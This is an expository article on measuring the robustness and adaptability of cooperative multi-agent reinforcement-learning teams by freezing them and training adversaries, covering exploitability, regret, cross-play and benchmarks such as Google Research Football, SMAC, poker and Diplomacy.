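# Training adversaries against a fixed team to measure the adaptability of cooperative reinforcement-learning teams

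## Cooperative teams, fixed policies and the meanings of adaptability

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning, several software agents learn by trial and error to act as a team. The agents usually train with a narrow range of partners and opponents, often with copies of themselves or against one scripted program, and a team that scores well in training may score badly with unfamiliar ones. One way to test this is to freeze the team, so that it stops learning, and train a new opponent that is rewarded for beating it. Related tests use opponents or teammates from other training runs. Researchers often discuss the results in terms of "adaptability", a word that covers several different abilities.

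### A football experiment from 2019

Google Research Football is a simulated football game that Google researchers released in 2019 for training agents. In one early experiment, they trained an agent, A, against the game's built-in scripted opponent until A won by an average of 4.25 goals a match. They then froze A and trained a second agent, B, against it. B beat A by an average of 11.93 goals, but lost by an average of 0.27 goals to the built-in opponent, which it had not met in training.

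A and B were each a single learner rather than a team of learners. On the simulator's mailing list, shehrumbk (2020) asked in *Agent Control* how many players a learner controls in the standard 11-against-11 match, and Anton Raichuk, who helped write the simulator, confirmed that it is one at a time. The learner controls the player with the ball or, when its team doesn't have the ball, roughly the player nearest to it. A built-in heuristic moves the other ten. B therefore learned to beat one trained controller and ten scripted players, so the result applies only by analogy to eleven agents that have learned to cooperate.

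The margin of 11.93 goals shows that ordinary training could find a way of playing that A's fixed policy could not cope with. It does not show how A would have fared against a range of other competent opponents, because B is a single opponent and an odd one. Nobody can tell whether losing by twelve goals is poor or normal without a second frozen policy attacked in the same way, with the same amount of training. A received no further training, so the experiment could not show how quickly it would have learned to stop B.

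B was rewarded in training only for success against A, and what it learned did not carry over to the built-in side, which A handled easily. The three results are non-transitive, because A beats the built-in side and B beats A, but B does not beat the built-in side. Ranking the three by B's win over A would have put B at the top.

### How a team learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. This rule is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the expected total of future rewards. In a cooperative team, all members receive the same reward. In simulated football, for example, a defender who never touched the ball gets the same reward for a goal as the striker who scored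 it.

The standard model of this setting is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes it as the tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩. I is the set of agents and S is the set of states the world can be in. At each step, all agents act simultaneously, with each agent i choosing an action from its own set Aᵢ, and T gives the probability of each next state. R is the single reward the team receives. No agent observes the state directly. Each receives a partial observation from its set Oᵢ, such as what one footballer can see, with probabilities given by O. H is the number of steps before play ends and γ is a discount on later rewards; most work uses one or the other.

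A single observation rarely gives an agent enough information, so a policy in this model normally uses the agent's whole history of observations and actions. Amato warns that policies that react only to the latest observation can do arbitrarily worse. Freezing a policy fixes the rule for choosing actions, but that rule may still map different histories to different actions. For example, a frozen defender with a memory can stand closer to a winger who has already gone past it twice.

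Most such teams learn by centralised training with decentralised execution. During training in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use information that no single agent will have later, such as the true state or the other agents' policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato knows of no formal definition of "centralised training with decentralised execution" and uses the term broadly.

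A Dec-POMDP does not represent an opponent separately. If the opponent follows a fixed script, its behaviour becomes part of the transition function T. Similarly, if the team's policy is fixed, the team becomes part of the adversary's environment. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) explains this for two players. The next state depends on the present state s, the adversary's action a and the victim's action v. A fixed victim policy supplies v, or a probability for each v, in every state, so the adversary faces a one-player problem that depends only on s and a. Any standard reinforcement-learning method can work on this problem. The adversary does not need to see the victim's parameters, but it must be able to play against the victim many times. If the victim has a memory, the memory's contents count as part of the state.

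### Self-play, cross-play and best response

Self-play is training in which agents learn by playing with or against copies or earlier versions of themselves. In cooperative games, agents trained this way tend to develop private conventions. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Agents that had trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. This convention works perfectly well between those agents, but a human partner has no way of guessing it.

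Cross-play exposes such conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the score for two-player games. Take two trained pairs, (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), and write J for the expected total reward of whichever pair is playing. The cross-play score is the mean of the two mixed pairings:

XP = ½ [J(a₁, b₂) + J(b₁, a₂)]

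With many training runs, the scores fill a square table. The average along the diagonal, where agents play with their training partners, is the self-play score, and the average of the other entries is the cross-play score. A large gap between the two means that the agents depend on arbitrary habits from training.

The separate runs usually differ only in their random seed, so they only weakly approximate agents trained independently by two laboratories. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters by varying the code-level details of one algorithm. Across eleven competent implementations, pairs from different implementations averaged 4.85 points and pairs from the same implementation averaged 4.89, so varying only the seed was a fair substitute in that case. They tested only one game and one cooperation method. A harder variant, which *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot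 Coordination* (2026) also describes, pairs agents that learned by different algorithms.

A best response to a teammate or opponent p, written BR(p), is a policy that scores as high as any policy can when playing with or against p. Researchers can compute an exact best response only in small games. In larger games they train an approximation, whose quality depends on their method and budget. B was an approximate best response to A, so its winning margin of 11.93 goals is a lower bound on what an exact best response would achieve.

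### Regret

A low score can mean that a policy played badly or that its co-player left it no chance. Regret separates the two. Write V(π, p) for the average score of policy π with co-player p. The regret of π with p is

V(BR(p), p) − V(π, p),

the best score attainable with that co-player minus the score that π obtained. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, use this quantity to train agents for unfamiliar teammates. Their definition comes with a condition on those teammates: each must be competent, in the sense that its best partner can reach some minimum score with it. A cook who blocks the kitchen door all day holds every partner to zero, and regret with that cook is zero as well, however clumsy the partner.

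In the football results, A beat the built-in side by 4.25 goals, so a learner can achieve that margin. B's margin against the same side was −0.27, which means its regret was at least 4.52 goals. If A's controller could have matched the built-in side's scripted play against B, A's heavy defeat by B was also avoidable, and its regret was at least 12.2 goals.

A policy often cannot achieve zero regret with every possible teammate. Wang and colleagues describe a task in which two agents each pick one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they pick different ones. One teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second. If success gives a reward of 1 and the policy under test takes the second object with probability q, its regret is 1 − q with the first teammate and q with the second. Its lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore ½, which it achieves by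 picking each object with equal probability.

Suppose the same pair repeats the task n times. A policy with a memory can toss a coin in the first round, note whether the choice succeeded, and choose correctly from then on. Its total regret stays at ½, while that of a policy that tosses a coin every round grows to n/2. Both policies have frozen parameters throughout, but only the one with a memory adapts.

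### The test environments

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit in the learning army has its own agent, which observes only what is within a fixed sight range, and all the agents share one reward. The game's scripted AI controls the enemy army, and its weaknesses are relevant to the case for more varied opponents.

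Google Research Football also has modes with several learners on one side, such as a five-a-side game in which learners can control all four outfield players at once. One group that trained a team by self-play noted on its project page, *multiagent team*, that its players came to depend completely on offsides in some training scenarios.

Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of Overcooked puts two cooks in a small kitchen. The cooks place three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns a shared reward of 20. In one of the kitchens, neither cook can serve a soup alone.

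The robot contests set one jointed robot against another in a physics simulator. Gleave and colleagues used a penalty shoot-out, a race in which a blocker tries to stop a runner, and sumo wrestling. Each side has only one robot, so the results are evidence about frozen policies but not about teamwork.

### Four abilities under one name

The most direct use of a frozen policy is to test its robustness, meaning whether it can keep an acceptable score against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The usual metric is exploitability, the policy's loss to a best-responding opponent relative to optimal play. Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. An attacker then has plenty of time to study the frozen model.

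Doing well against unfamiliar opponents is different from doing well against a tailored opponent, even though a tailored opponent is also unfamiliar at first. Held-out opponents come from other training runs, other algorithms or a scripted program, and nobody has shaped them around the weaknesses of the policy under test. The usual measure is the average score over a pool of these opponents, which depends on which opponents are in the pool. B's match against the built-in side was a test of this kind with only one opponent.

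Unfamiliar teammates pose a different problem from unfamiliar opponents because an opponent's mistakes help the agent, while a teammate's mistakes hurt them both. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees. In the competitive tree, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects a score of 3 but gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative tree, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8, but the pair gets 1, the worst possible result, when the partner blunders. Agents can also fail when the partner makes no mistake. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes trained agents in the simplest Overcooked kitchen that made no meaningful progress once a human player did something as harmless as leaving plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others picked up the same onion and put it down again.

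Research on cooperating with unfamiliar teammates goes by two names, ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination. In its strict form, zero-shot coordination assumes that the partners' designers have agreed on a training algorithm and share nothing else.

Unlike these three abilities, online adaptation requires a policy to change its behaviour in response to its co-players during play, and to score better as a result. A policy can be perfectly robust without adapting at all. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with equal probability breaks even on average against every opponent, including one trained to beat it. It also only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, although paper would win every round. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, its average regret against that opponent is one point per round.

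A frozen network can adapt in this sense if it has a memory. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) includes a test in Agar.io, a game in which players grow by swallowing smaller ones. A trained policy played 175 steps with one type of co-player, cooperative or competitive, and then 175 steps with the other. It cooperated with the cooperative partners and avoided exploitation by the competitive ones. When teammates switch strategy during an episode, a single best response is too weak a benchmark, so *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) measures regret against a sequence of responses that can change a limited number of times.

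Some researchers let the parameters change as well. In *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave Hanabi agents further training with new partners. Their measure, adaptation regret, adds up the shortfall from the best-response score over all the games played while the agent is learning. An agent can keep it low by starting well or by improving fast. The leading methods needed millions of interactions to adjust to a new partner. A test that freezes the team cannot measure this kind of learning.

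### The 2025 survey and where a frozen-team test fits

Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to clarify the vocabulary. They place adaptability where scalability, robustness and generalisation overlap, so robustness is only one part of it, and they divide adaptability into types according to what adapts.

Learning adaptability is the training algorithm's ability to train stably with more agents, with a different mix of cooperation and competition, or when agents act asynchronously. Policy adaptability is the trained policy's ability to generalise to related tasks, other roles or unseen partners without retraining. Scenario-driven adaptability is whether benchmarks offer enough variety to train and test the other two.

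A frozen-team test mainly measures policy adaptability, because only the finished policy is examined. It provides little evidence about the algorithm that produced the policy. To evaluate the algorithm, an experimenter would have to train several teams with it, attack each one, and compare the results with those of a rival algorithm under the same attack. A trained adversary also adds a new scenario to a benchmark, but whether SMAC or Overcooked supports such an adversary depends on the software, not the team.

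The test covers only a small part of even policy adaptability. Hu and colleagues include changes in the number of agents, the objective and the partners. They also count methods that learn to adjust quickly to new tasks, so their category covers both policies that generalise without changing and policies that adapt. The test changes only the opponent and keeps the task, team size and teammates as they were in training. Replacing a teammate with a hostile one comes closer to the survey's question about unseen partners, but that question concerns partners with unfamiliar habits who still share the team's goal.

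## The case for testing a team against an opponent trained to beat it

Researchers often rank game-playing programs by having them play one another, but the averages from such matches can hide large weaknesses. At the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em finished their matches within 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand of each other. (The big blind is the compulsory bet that opens play.) In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) built an opponent, called local best response, that tailors its play to one program at a time. It uses the program's known strategy to work out which cards the program probably holds, and then picks the best immediate action. The four programs they tested, which included the second and third finishers of 2016, lost between about 3,300 and 5,100 thousandths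 of a big blind per hand, compared with 750 for a player who folds every hand.

The competition's ranking was also a poor guide to this weakness. Act1 finished third in the competition and was beaten there by Slumbot, but it lost the least of the four when tested for this weakness.

The opponents that a team meets in training and in competition try to beat teams in general. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that tests teams in eleven-a-side football, names overfitting to particular opponent teams as one reason trained teams lack robustness.

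A more skilful opponent doesn't necessarily expose the flaws either. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) describes this problem in Connect Four, where a program can compute perfect moves. A policy that learned by copying expert games may have memorised the experts' lines of play, and a perfect opponent may never lead it away from them. A different opponent can make an odd early move to take the policy into unfamiliar positions, wait for a mistake and then win. The study therefore used an opponent trained specifically to exploit the policy.

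Such opponents may become common even if they are rare today. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about its program for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances. If a strong program becomes popular, other players have a reason to develop strategies against it, and its average score against today's players becomes a poor predictor of its later results.

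In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a policy that maximises its worst-case score is guaranteed not to lose on average to any opponent, provided it plays both seats equally often. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives this as the main attraction of such policies. An average score against a pool of opponents offers no comparable guarantee, because the next opponent may not resemble those in the pool.

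### Why freezing the team leaves one learner

Gleave and colleagues argue that, with two players, a frozen opponent becomes part of the adversary's environment. The argument extends to a team whose members have memories.

Suppose the team has n members. Member i picks action aᵢ with probability πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), where hᵢ is its own history of observations and actions. Write a for the members' joint action, h for all their histories together and b for the adversary's action. The world moves from state s to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b), and the team receives reward R(s, a, b). The members choose separately, so the probability of a joint action is a product:

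π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

Once the team is frozen, each of these factors is a fixed function. Averaging over the team's actions gives a transition rule and a reward that depend on the adversary's action alone:

T_π(s′ | s, h, b) = Σₐ π(a | h) T(s′ | s, a, b)

r_π(s, h, b) = −Σₐ π(a | h) R(s, a, b)

The histories also grow by a fixed rule, because each member adds its latest action and observation. The pair (s, h) can therefore serve as the state of an ordinary single-agent problem, and the policy with the highest expected total of r_π is the best response to the team. Nobody has to compute the sums, because running the frozen team in a simulator produces samples from them.

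For example, suppose two frozen guards each independently watch the left door with probability 0.7 and the right door otherwise, and a thief gets away if neither guard is at the door it chooses. The thief gets away with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it chooses the left door and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if it chooses the right. A learning thief can find the better door by trying both often enough, without knowing what the guards are doing or how many there are.

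The adversary usually observes only part of the state and none of the team's memories, so it may need a memory of its own. The problem can be very hard, but only the adversary is learning. If the team kept learning too, π would change over time and the two equations would no longer describe a fixed problem.

### Running the test

The experimenter first saves the team's parameters and fixes everything else that affects its choices, including how randomly it samples actions, how long it searches before each move and whether its memory carries over between matches. These settings can change the result considerably. For example, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, found their agents easier to exploit when the agents sampled less randomly.

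The adversary's reward is normally the negative of the team's score. In a strictly competitive game, this is the same as the adversary's own score. In other games the two differ, and an adversary that maximises its own score may pass up easy ways to hurt the team.

Methods also differ in how much access the adversary needs to the team. Some need only practice games, but local best response also needs the probabilities that the frozen policy gives to each action. Anthony and colleagues' strongest exploiter also used the target's own estimates of how good each position was.

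However, an adversary must not see more than the rules allow. A poker exploiter that looks at the other player's cards could win more than any legal opponent, and its winnings would no longer measure a flaw in that player's policy.

The result also depends on which moves the adversary can make. Lisý and Bowling tested a poker program that had computed its strategy for only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the program when restricted to those sizes. With 56 betting options in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 thousandths per hand.

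The adversary's training budget, measured in games or steps, should be the same for every team in a comparison. Because a single training run can fail by chance, experimenters usually train several adversaries and keep the strongest. For example, *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies systems of up to thousands of agents, fixes the policy of all agents but one and trains three replacements for the remaining agent. Each replacement uses a different method and starting point and trains for 50,000 episodes. The estimate comes from the best of the three, averaged over 1,000 evaluation episodes.

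Choosing the strongest adversary and measuring its strength require separate sets of games. Suppose three adversaries each have a true win rate of 50% and each plays 100 games. By luck, the best of the three will show a win rate of about 54% on average. Measuring the chosen adversary's win rate on new games removes this bias. For the final evaluation, the experimenter stops the adversary's training and turns off the random moves it used for exploration.

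### Exploitability and NashConv

The exact definition of exploitability starts from two sides whose expected scores, u₁ and u₂, add up to zero. The value of the game for side 1, written v₁*, is what side 1 scores when both sides play optimally. If side 1 uses policy π₁ and its opponent plays the best response BR(π₁), side 1 falls short of that value by

δ₁(π₁) = v₁* − u₁(π₁, BR(π₁)).

NashConv adds up the shortfalls of both sides, and exploitability in the usual formula is NashConv divided by the number of players. In a two-player zero-sum game the values v₁* and v₂* cancel, which leaves

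NashConv(π₁, π₂) = u₁(BR(π₂), π₂) + u₂(π₁, BR(π₁)).

NashConv is the total that the two best responders win, so an evaluator can compute it without knowing how to play the game optimally. If both players in rock-paper-scissors always choose rock, each best responder wins 1 point per round, so NashConv is 2 and exploitability is 1. If both players choose each move with equal probability, both measures are 0.

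A test that freezes only one team measures only that team's shortfall, so the value of the game matters. In a symmetric game the value is zero, so the adversary's average margin is the team's exploitability. In a game with attackers and defenders, a team may lose heavily just because defending is hard. For games with more players, Gray and colleagues use the average amount one player gains by switching to a best response while everyone else keeps the tested policy.

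Approximate NashConv and approximate exploitability use a trained adversary instead of the exact best response, so they are lower bounds on the exact figures. Some studies report only a win rate. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, an exploiter trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, eventually won more than half its games against policies from every baseline method, so none of those policies could have been close to optimal.

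Exploitability can now be computed exactly in more games than before. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released programs that do this for five large games and used them to evaluate more than 7,000 training runs. Researchers had spent a decade developing specialised algorithms for imperfect-information games, partly because they thought simple self-play failed there. Measured by exploitability, the specialised algorithms did no better than generic ones such as PPO.

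### How close a learned adversary gets to the exact answer

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general method for games too large for exact calculation. Local best response relies on a rule of thumb for poker, which assumes that both players will only check or call after its next action. The new method replaces this rule with a search that learns.

At each decision, the adversary uses the frozen policy to calculate how likely each possible hidden hand is, given the opponent's actions so far. It draws one hand from this distribution and simulates how play might continue, with the frozen policy choosing the opponent's moves. If the simulation stops early, a neural network estimates the outcome. After many simulations (800 in the poker and dice experiments), the adversary chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one. The network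 then trains on the search results and final scores, which improves later searches.

In six tests on two small games, Liar's Dice and Leduc poker (a version of poker with a tiny deck), the method found between 86% and 99.6% of the exact NashConv. The lowest figure came from a neural-network version playing an opponent that moved at random in Leduc poker. A version that stored its estimates in a table found 99.6% against the same opponent.

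These tests included agents trained with A2C, another standard learning algorithm. In Leduc poker, the A2C agent lost 0.72 points per game to a nearly optimal program. Its exact NashConv was 4.78, or 2.39 points per seat, so the program won only about 30% of what a best response would. A player that moved at random had a NashConv of 4.74, slightly better than the trained agent's. A nearly optimal program is a poor test for flaws because its strategy limits its own losses and isn't tailored to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. The gap was much smaller in Liar's Dice, where the A2C agent lost 0.655 points per game to the nearly optimal program, against 0.79 per seat to a best response.

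In two-player Texas hold'em, Timbers and colleagues also tried three very simple strategies for which they knew the exact answers. The figures are in big blinds per game.

| Frozen strategy | Exact NashConv | Learned search | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Random moves | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned search found only 69% of the exact value against the player that always calls. Local best response found 99%, because its rule of thumb describes this opponent perfectly. Against a player that moves at random, the learned search was far better. These errors are large enough to distort comparisons between policies. Judged by the learned search, always calling looks barely worse than always folding, although its exact NashConv is more than 50% higher. So even when two teams face the same attack with the same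 budget, the adversary may find one team's flaws easier to learn than the other's.

For chess and Go, the group trained its own versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by self-play and searches before each move. In chess, the adversary learned to exploit a version trained for 50,000 steps but failed against versions trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of feedback, because the adversary started from scratch and never won. This explanation seems plausible, and if it is right, the failure is weak evidence that the later versions were sound.

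The adversary beat the Go program, which had won every game against two established Go programs. The exploit depended on how the computer scored the final board. The Go program passed when the board was almost full, while its network was predicting a certain win. The automatic scoring then gave the game to the adversary, whereas human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the same board as a win for the Go program. Passing was a real error under the simulator's rules, but a narrow one that reveals little about the program's skill at Go.

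These experiments took a lot of computing power. The runs in large games used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day. In Leduc poker, an exact best response takes 30 millionths of a second and the learned search takes 150 seconds, so learned search makes sense only where exact calculation is impossible.

### How much training an exploit takes

Very different policies can have the same exploitability. A strong chess program that loses to one obscure sequence of moves is as exploitable as one that resigns at once, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore proposed also looking at how much training an adversary needs before it starts to win.

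Their Go results show how this could work. The adversary beat the program no matter how many simulations the program ran before each move, so the final scores were all alike. But the adversary needed more training to find an exploit when the program ran more simulations, so the amount of training distinguished versions of the program with similar final scores.

A weakness of the measure is that it depends on the adversary. A better learning algorithm or a lucky starting point can make a flaw look easy to find. Timbers and colleagues found that the number of simulations in the adversary's search greatly affected its performance. Training effort is most useful for comparing several frozen policies under one fixed attack, and a curve of the adversary's score against its training time is more informative than a single number.

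Anthony and colleagues did something similar for Diplomacy. Their exploiter samples some candidate moves, estimates how each would fare against the other players' likely moves, and plays the best. One exploiter had access to the target's own policy and position estimates. Another used a policy copied from human games, position estimates from an unrelated training run, and only a few samples of the target's behaviour. As the Diplomacy agents trained, the second exploiter did worse, while the strongest exploiter they found did about as well as before and reached a win rate of 48%. The agents still had large flaws after training, but those flaws were harder for an opponent with little information to exploit.

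### Exploiters in Diplomacy and Liar's Poker

Gray and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an exploiter against six frozen copies of one policy. Seven equal players would each score 14.3% on average, but the exploiter scored at least 54% against a policy trained to imitate human players. The group's main program, SearchBot, was too slow to train against because it needed at least a minute per turn. They instead trained a faster network to imitate SearchBot and trained an exploiter against this clone, which scored at least 42%. They think SearchBot itself is almost certainly harder to exploit than the clone, but they could not test this directly.

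They also asked two leading human players to look for weaknesses, over 35 games against each program. The humans averaged 22.5% against the imitation policy, well below the trained exploiter's 54%, and only 5.7% against SearchBot. Gray and colleagues conclude that expert humans cannot exploit SearchBot. The imitation policy results suggest some caution about human testing in general, because the trained exploiter did much better than the experts, though it also had far more practice.

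The six frozen copies in Diplomacy are rivals who sometimes cooperate, not a team with a shared reward. Nor are the players in Liar's Poker, who hold hidden digits and bid on how often a digit appears across all hands, a team with a shared reward. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained a program called Solly by self-play on a reduced version of the game. To test it with three players, they froze two copies of Solly and trained an exploiter in the remaining seat. They trained a separate exploiter for each seat, with a budget of a million steps.

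Dewey and colleagues repeated this against versions of Solly saved at different points in its training. An exploiter won about 1.0 unit per round from a version with 10,000 steps of training, but only about 0.25 from advanced versions. The maximum is 2 units, for a player who wins every round with a successful bid. Self-play made Solly much harder to exploit but did not remove all its flaws. A larger exploiter network did no better, so network size was probably not the limit, though a different learning method might still have found more flaws. The group averaged the last ten evaluations, which avoids picking out one lucky result.

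### When the adversary is itself a team

The exploiters in Diplomacy and Liar's Poker each control one player. A football team's natural opponent is another team, whose score depends on what its members can share with each other.

The simplest adversary of this kind is a central controller that receives every member's observations and chooses every member's action. It is a single learner, so the reduction applies unchanged. The difficulty is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. Five players with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Each of the controller's players also acts on what all of them can see, which is an advantage that separate players lack.

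Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, distinguish teams that can communicate during play, teams that can only agree on plans beforehand, and teams that can do neither. These differences can greatly change how well a team does against the same frozen opponent. Adapting one of their examples to football, suppose a frozen goalkeeper dives left or right with equal probability. One attacker sees the dive but cannot shoot, and the other must shoot without seeing it. They score every time if the first attacker can tell the second which way the keeper dived, and half the time otherwise. The keeper's measured weakness is therefore twice as large when the attackers can communicate, even though the keeper's policy is the same.

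Randomising together brings no such benefit against a frozen opponent. If a team tossed a shared coin before the match to choose between two joint plans, its average score would lie between the scores of the two plans, so it would do at least as well by always using the better one.

Shared randomness matters for the team under test because its opponent learns to respond to how it plays. Von Stengel and Koller introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium in 1997. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the best that team members can guarantee themselves against an adversary when they plan together but must randomise separately. Suppose two teammates and an adversary each choose heads or tails, and the team scores 1 if both teammates match the adversary. The team can guarantee an average score of ¼ with separate coins and ½ with one shared coin.

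Basilico and colleagues call the ratio between these two values the price of uncorrelation. With n players, including the adversary, and m actions each, this ratio can reach mⁿ⁻², which is 2 in the coin game. *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that decentralised policies cannot reproduce the effect of the shared coin.

A fair standard for judging the exploitability of a team with separate policies is therefore the most that such policies can guarantee. If each frozen teammate tosses a separate coin, the team guarantees ¼, and no other pair of separate policies can guarantee more. An evaluator who takes ½ as the standard of optimal play would still report a shortfall of ¼. The convenient formula for NashConv also fails, because it works only if the two sides' values cancel. Here the team can guarantee only ¼, while the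 adversary cannot hold a coordinated pair below ½.

Finding a best response is also harder for a decentralised adversary than for a central controller. Celli and Gatti prove that computing a team's best response to a fixed opponent is APX-hard if its members cannot communicate during play. Under standard assumptions, this means that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best score in every game. Lack of communication may matter less in typical games. In their random three-player games with about 2,000 possible endings, it cut a team's score by an average factor of less than 2, although the theoretical maximum was more than 45.

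An adversary team may also miss an exploit that requires its members to change together if each member adjusts only its own policy. *Fictitious Cross-Play* (2023) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors for teams of two, in which each player chooses 0 or 1. Two 0s make rock, two 1s make scissors and a mixed pair makes paper. Suppose the frozen team always plays scissors and both members of the adversary start with 1, so every round is a tie. If one member switches to 0, the pair plays paper and loses, so neither has a reason to switch alone. If both switch, they play rock and win every round.

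Separate learners may or may not find this exploit, depending on where they start. If a member's teammate chooses 0 with probability q, the member gains 3q − 1 points on average by choosing 0 instead of 1. If both members start with a probability above ⅓ of choosing 0, they will drift towards rock. If both start below ⅓, they will drift towards scissors and draw every round, and the test will measure an exploitability of 0 when the true figure is 1. A central controller that tries all four joint actions finds rock at once.

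Experimenters sometimes start an exploiter from a copy of the frozen policy to save training time, as Gray and colleagues did for their single-player exploiter in Diplomacy. For a decentralised team in this game, a copy would be the worst possible start. *Fictitious Cross-Play* starts its exploiter teams from random policies or early, half-trained ones to avoid getting stuck in this way.

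## The case for testing a team against many unfamiliar opponents

An opponent trained to beat a frozen team needs a great many practice games against it, and few of the opponents the team meets after training will have played that many. In a public competition, for example, a team mostly plays teams whose designers prepared for the competition in general. On this view, researchers should measure a team's average performance against opponents like the ones it will meet, and keep the test opponents out of its training.

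Write J(π, y) for the expected score of team policy π against opponent y, and D for the probability distribution of the opponents the team will meet. The quantity of interest is then

G(π) = E[J(π, y)], with y drawn from D,

whereas a test with a trained adversary estimates the lowest value of J(π, y) over all possible opponents. The two can rank teams in opposite orders. Suppose one team wins 95% of its matches against 999 opponents in every 1,000 and always loses to the remaining one, while another team wins 40% of its matches against everybody. The second team has the better worst case, but almost anyone who had to enter one of them in a competition would pick the first.

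The poker programs that Lisý and Bowling tested are a real example of this. Each of the four lost more to the opponent tailored to it than it would have by folding every hand, yet nobody would expect a player who always folds to do well in the annual competition. Similarly, agent A in the football experiment lost heavily to agent B but easily beat the scripted side.

A held-out set of opponents also makes teams easier to compare, because every team faces the same ones. A trained adversary may find one team's flaws and miss another's, as happened with the simple poker strategies that Timbers and colleagues tried. Playing matches also takes much less computation than training a new adversary for each team.

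The argument assumes that D stays roughly the same. This may stop being true once a team becomes popular, as Gray and colleagues pointed out for Diplomacy.

### The enemy in the StarCraft benchmark

In standard SMAC, teams train and test against the same enemy, which is much simpler than people thought.

Samvelyan and colleagues described the opponent in SMAC as StarCraft II's built-in AI on the "very difficult" setting. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, doubted this because the enemy units behaved so simply. On three SMAC maps, they had the agents act at random, kept the random seed fixed and varied the AI's difficulty level. The enemy behaved identically every time, and the agents' rewards matched to at least the tenth decimal place. Removing the AI player from the game also changed nothing. They concluded that the built-in AI apparently never gives the enemy units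 any orders. The units' only order, from a script in each map file, is to advance to a point, usually where the team starts, and attack anything they meet on the way.

*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that enemy units can get stuck at their destination if they meet nobody on the way. A team can hide until this happens and then kill the enemy units one at a time. Many trained teams win this way on a map where they are outnumbered nine units to eight, so their win rates on that map are poor evidence that they can win an open fight.

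*StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Ellis and colleagues that teams whose agents observed only their own identity and the current time step did about as well as teams with full observations. Such teams cannot react to anything their opponents do, so a team can score highly in SMAC without any online adaptation.

### Mixing two scripts

Deng and colleagues first tested how much a small change in the enemy's behaviour matters. They used a map where ten marines fight eleven and wrote two simple enemy scripts, one that has enemy units shoot at the nearest marine and one that has them shoot at the weakest. The learning algorithms were QMIX, which learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the whole team, and MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams.

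After 2 million training steps, both algorithms won all or nearly all their battles when they trained and tested against a single script. When the enemy chose between the two scripts at random in both training and testing, QMIX won 36.88% and MAPPO won 39.38%.

The two scripts require opposite responses. If the enemy shoots at the nearest marine, a wounded marine should step back. If it shoots at the weakest, the wounded marine should step forward to draw fire while the others attack. Deng and colleagues attribute the low scores to the time agents need to work out which script they are facing.

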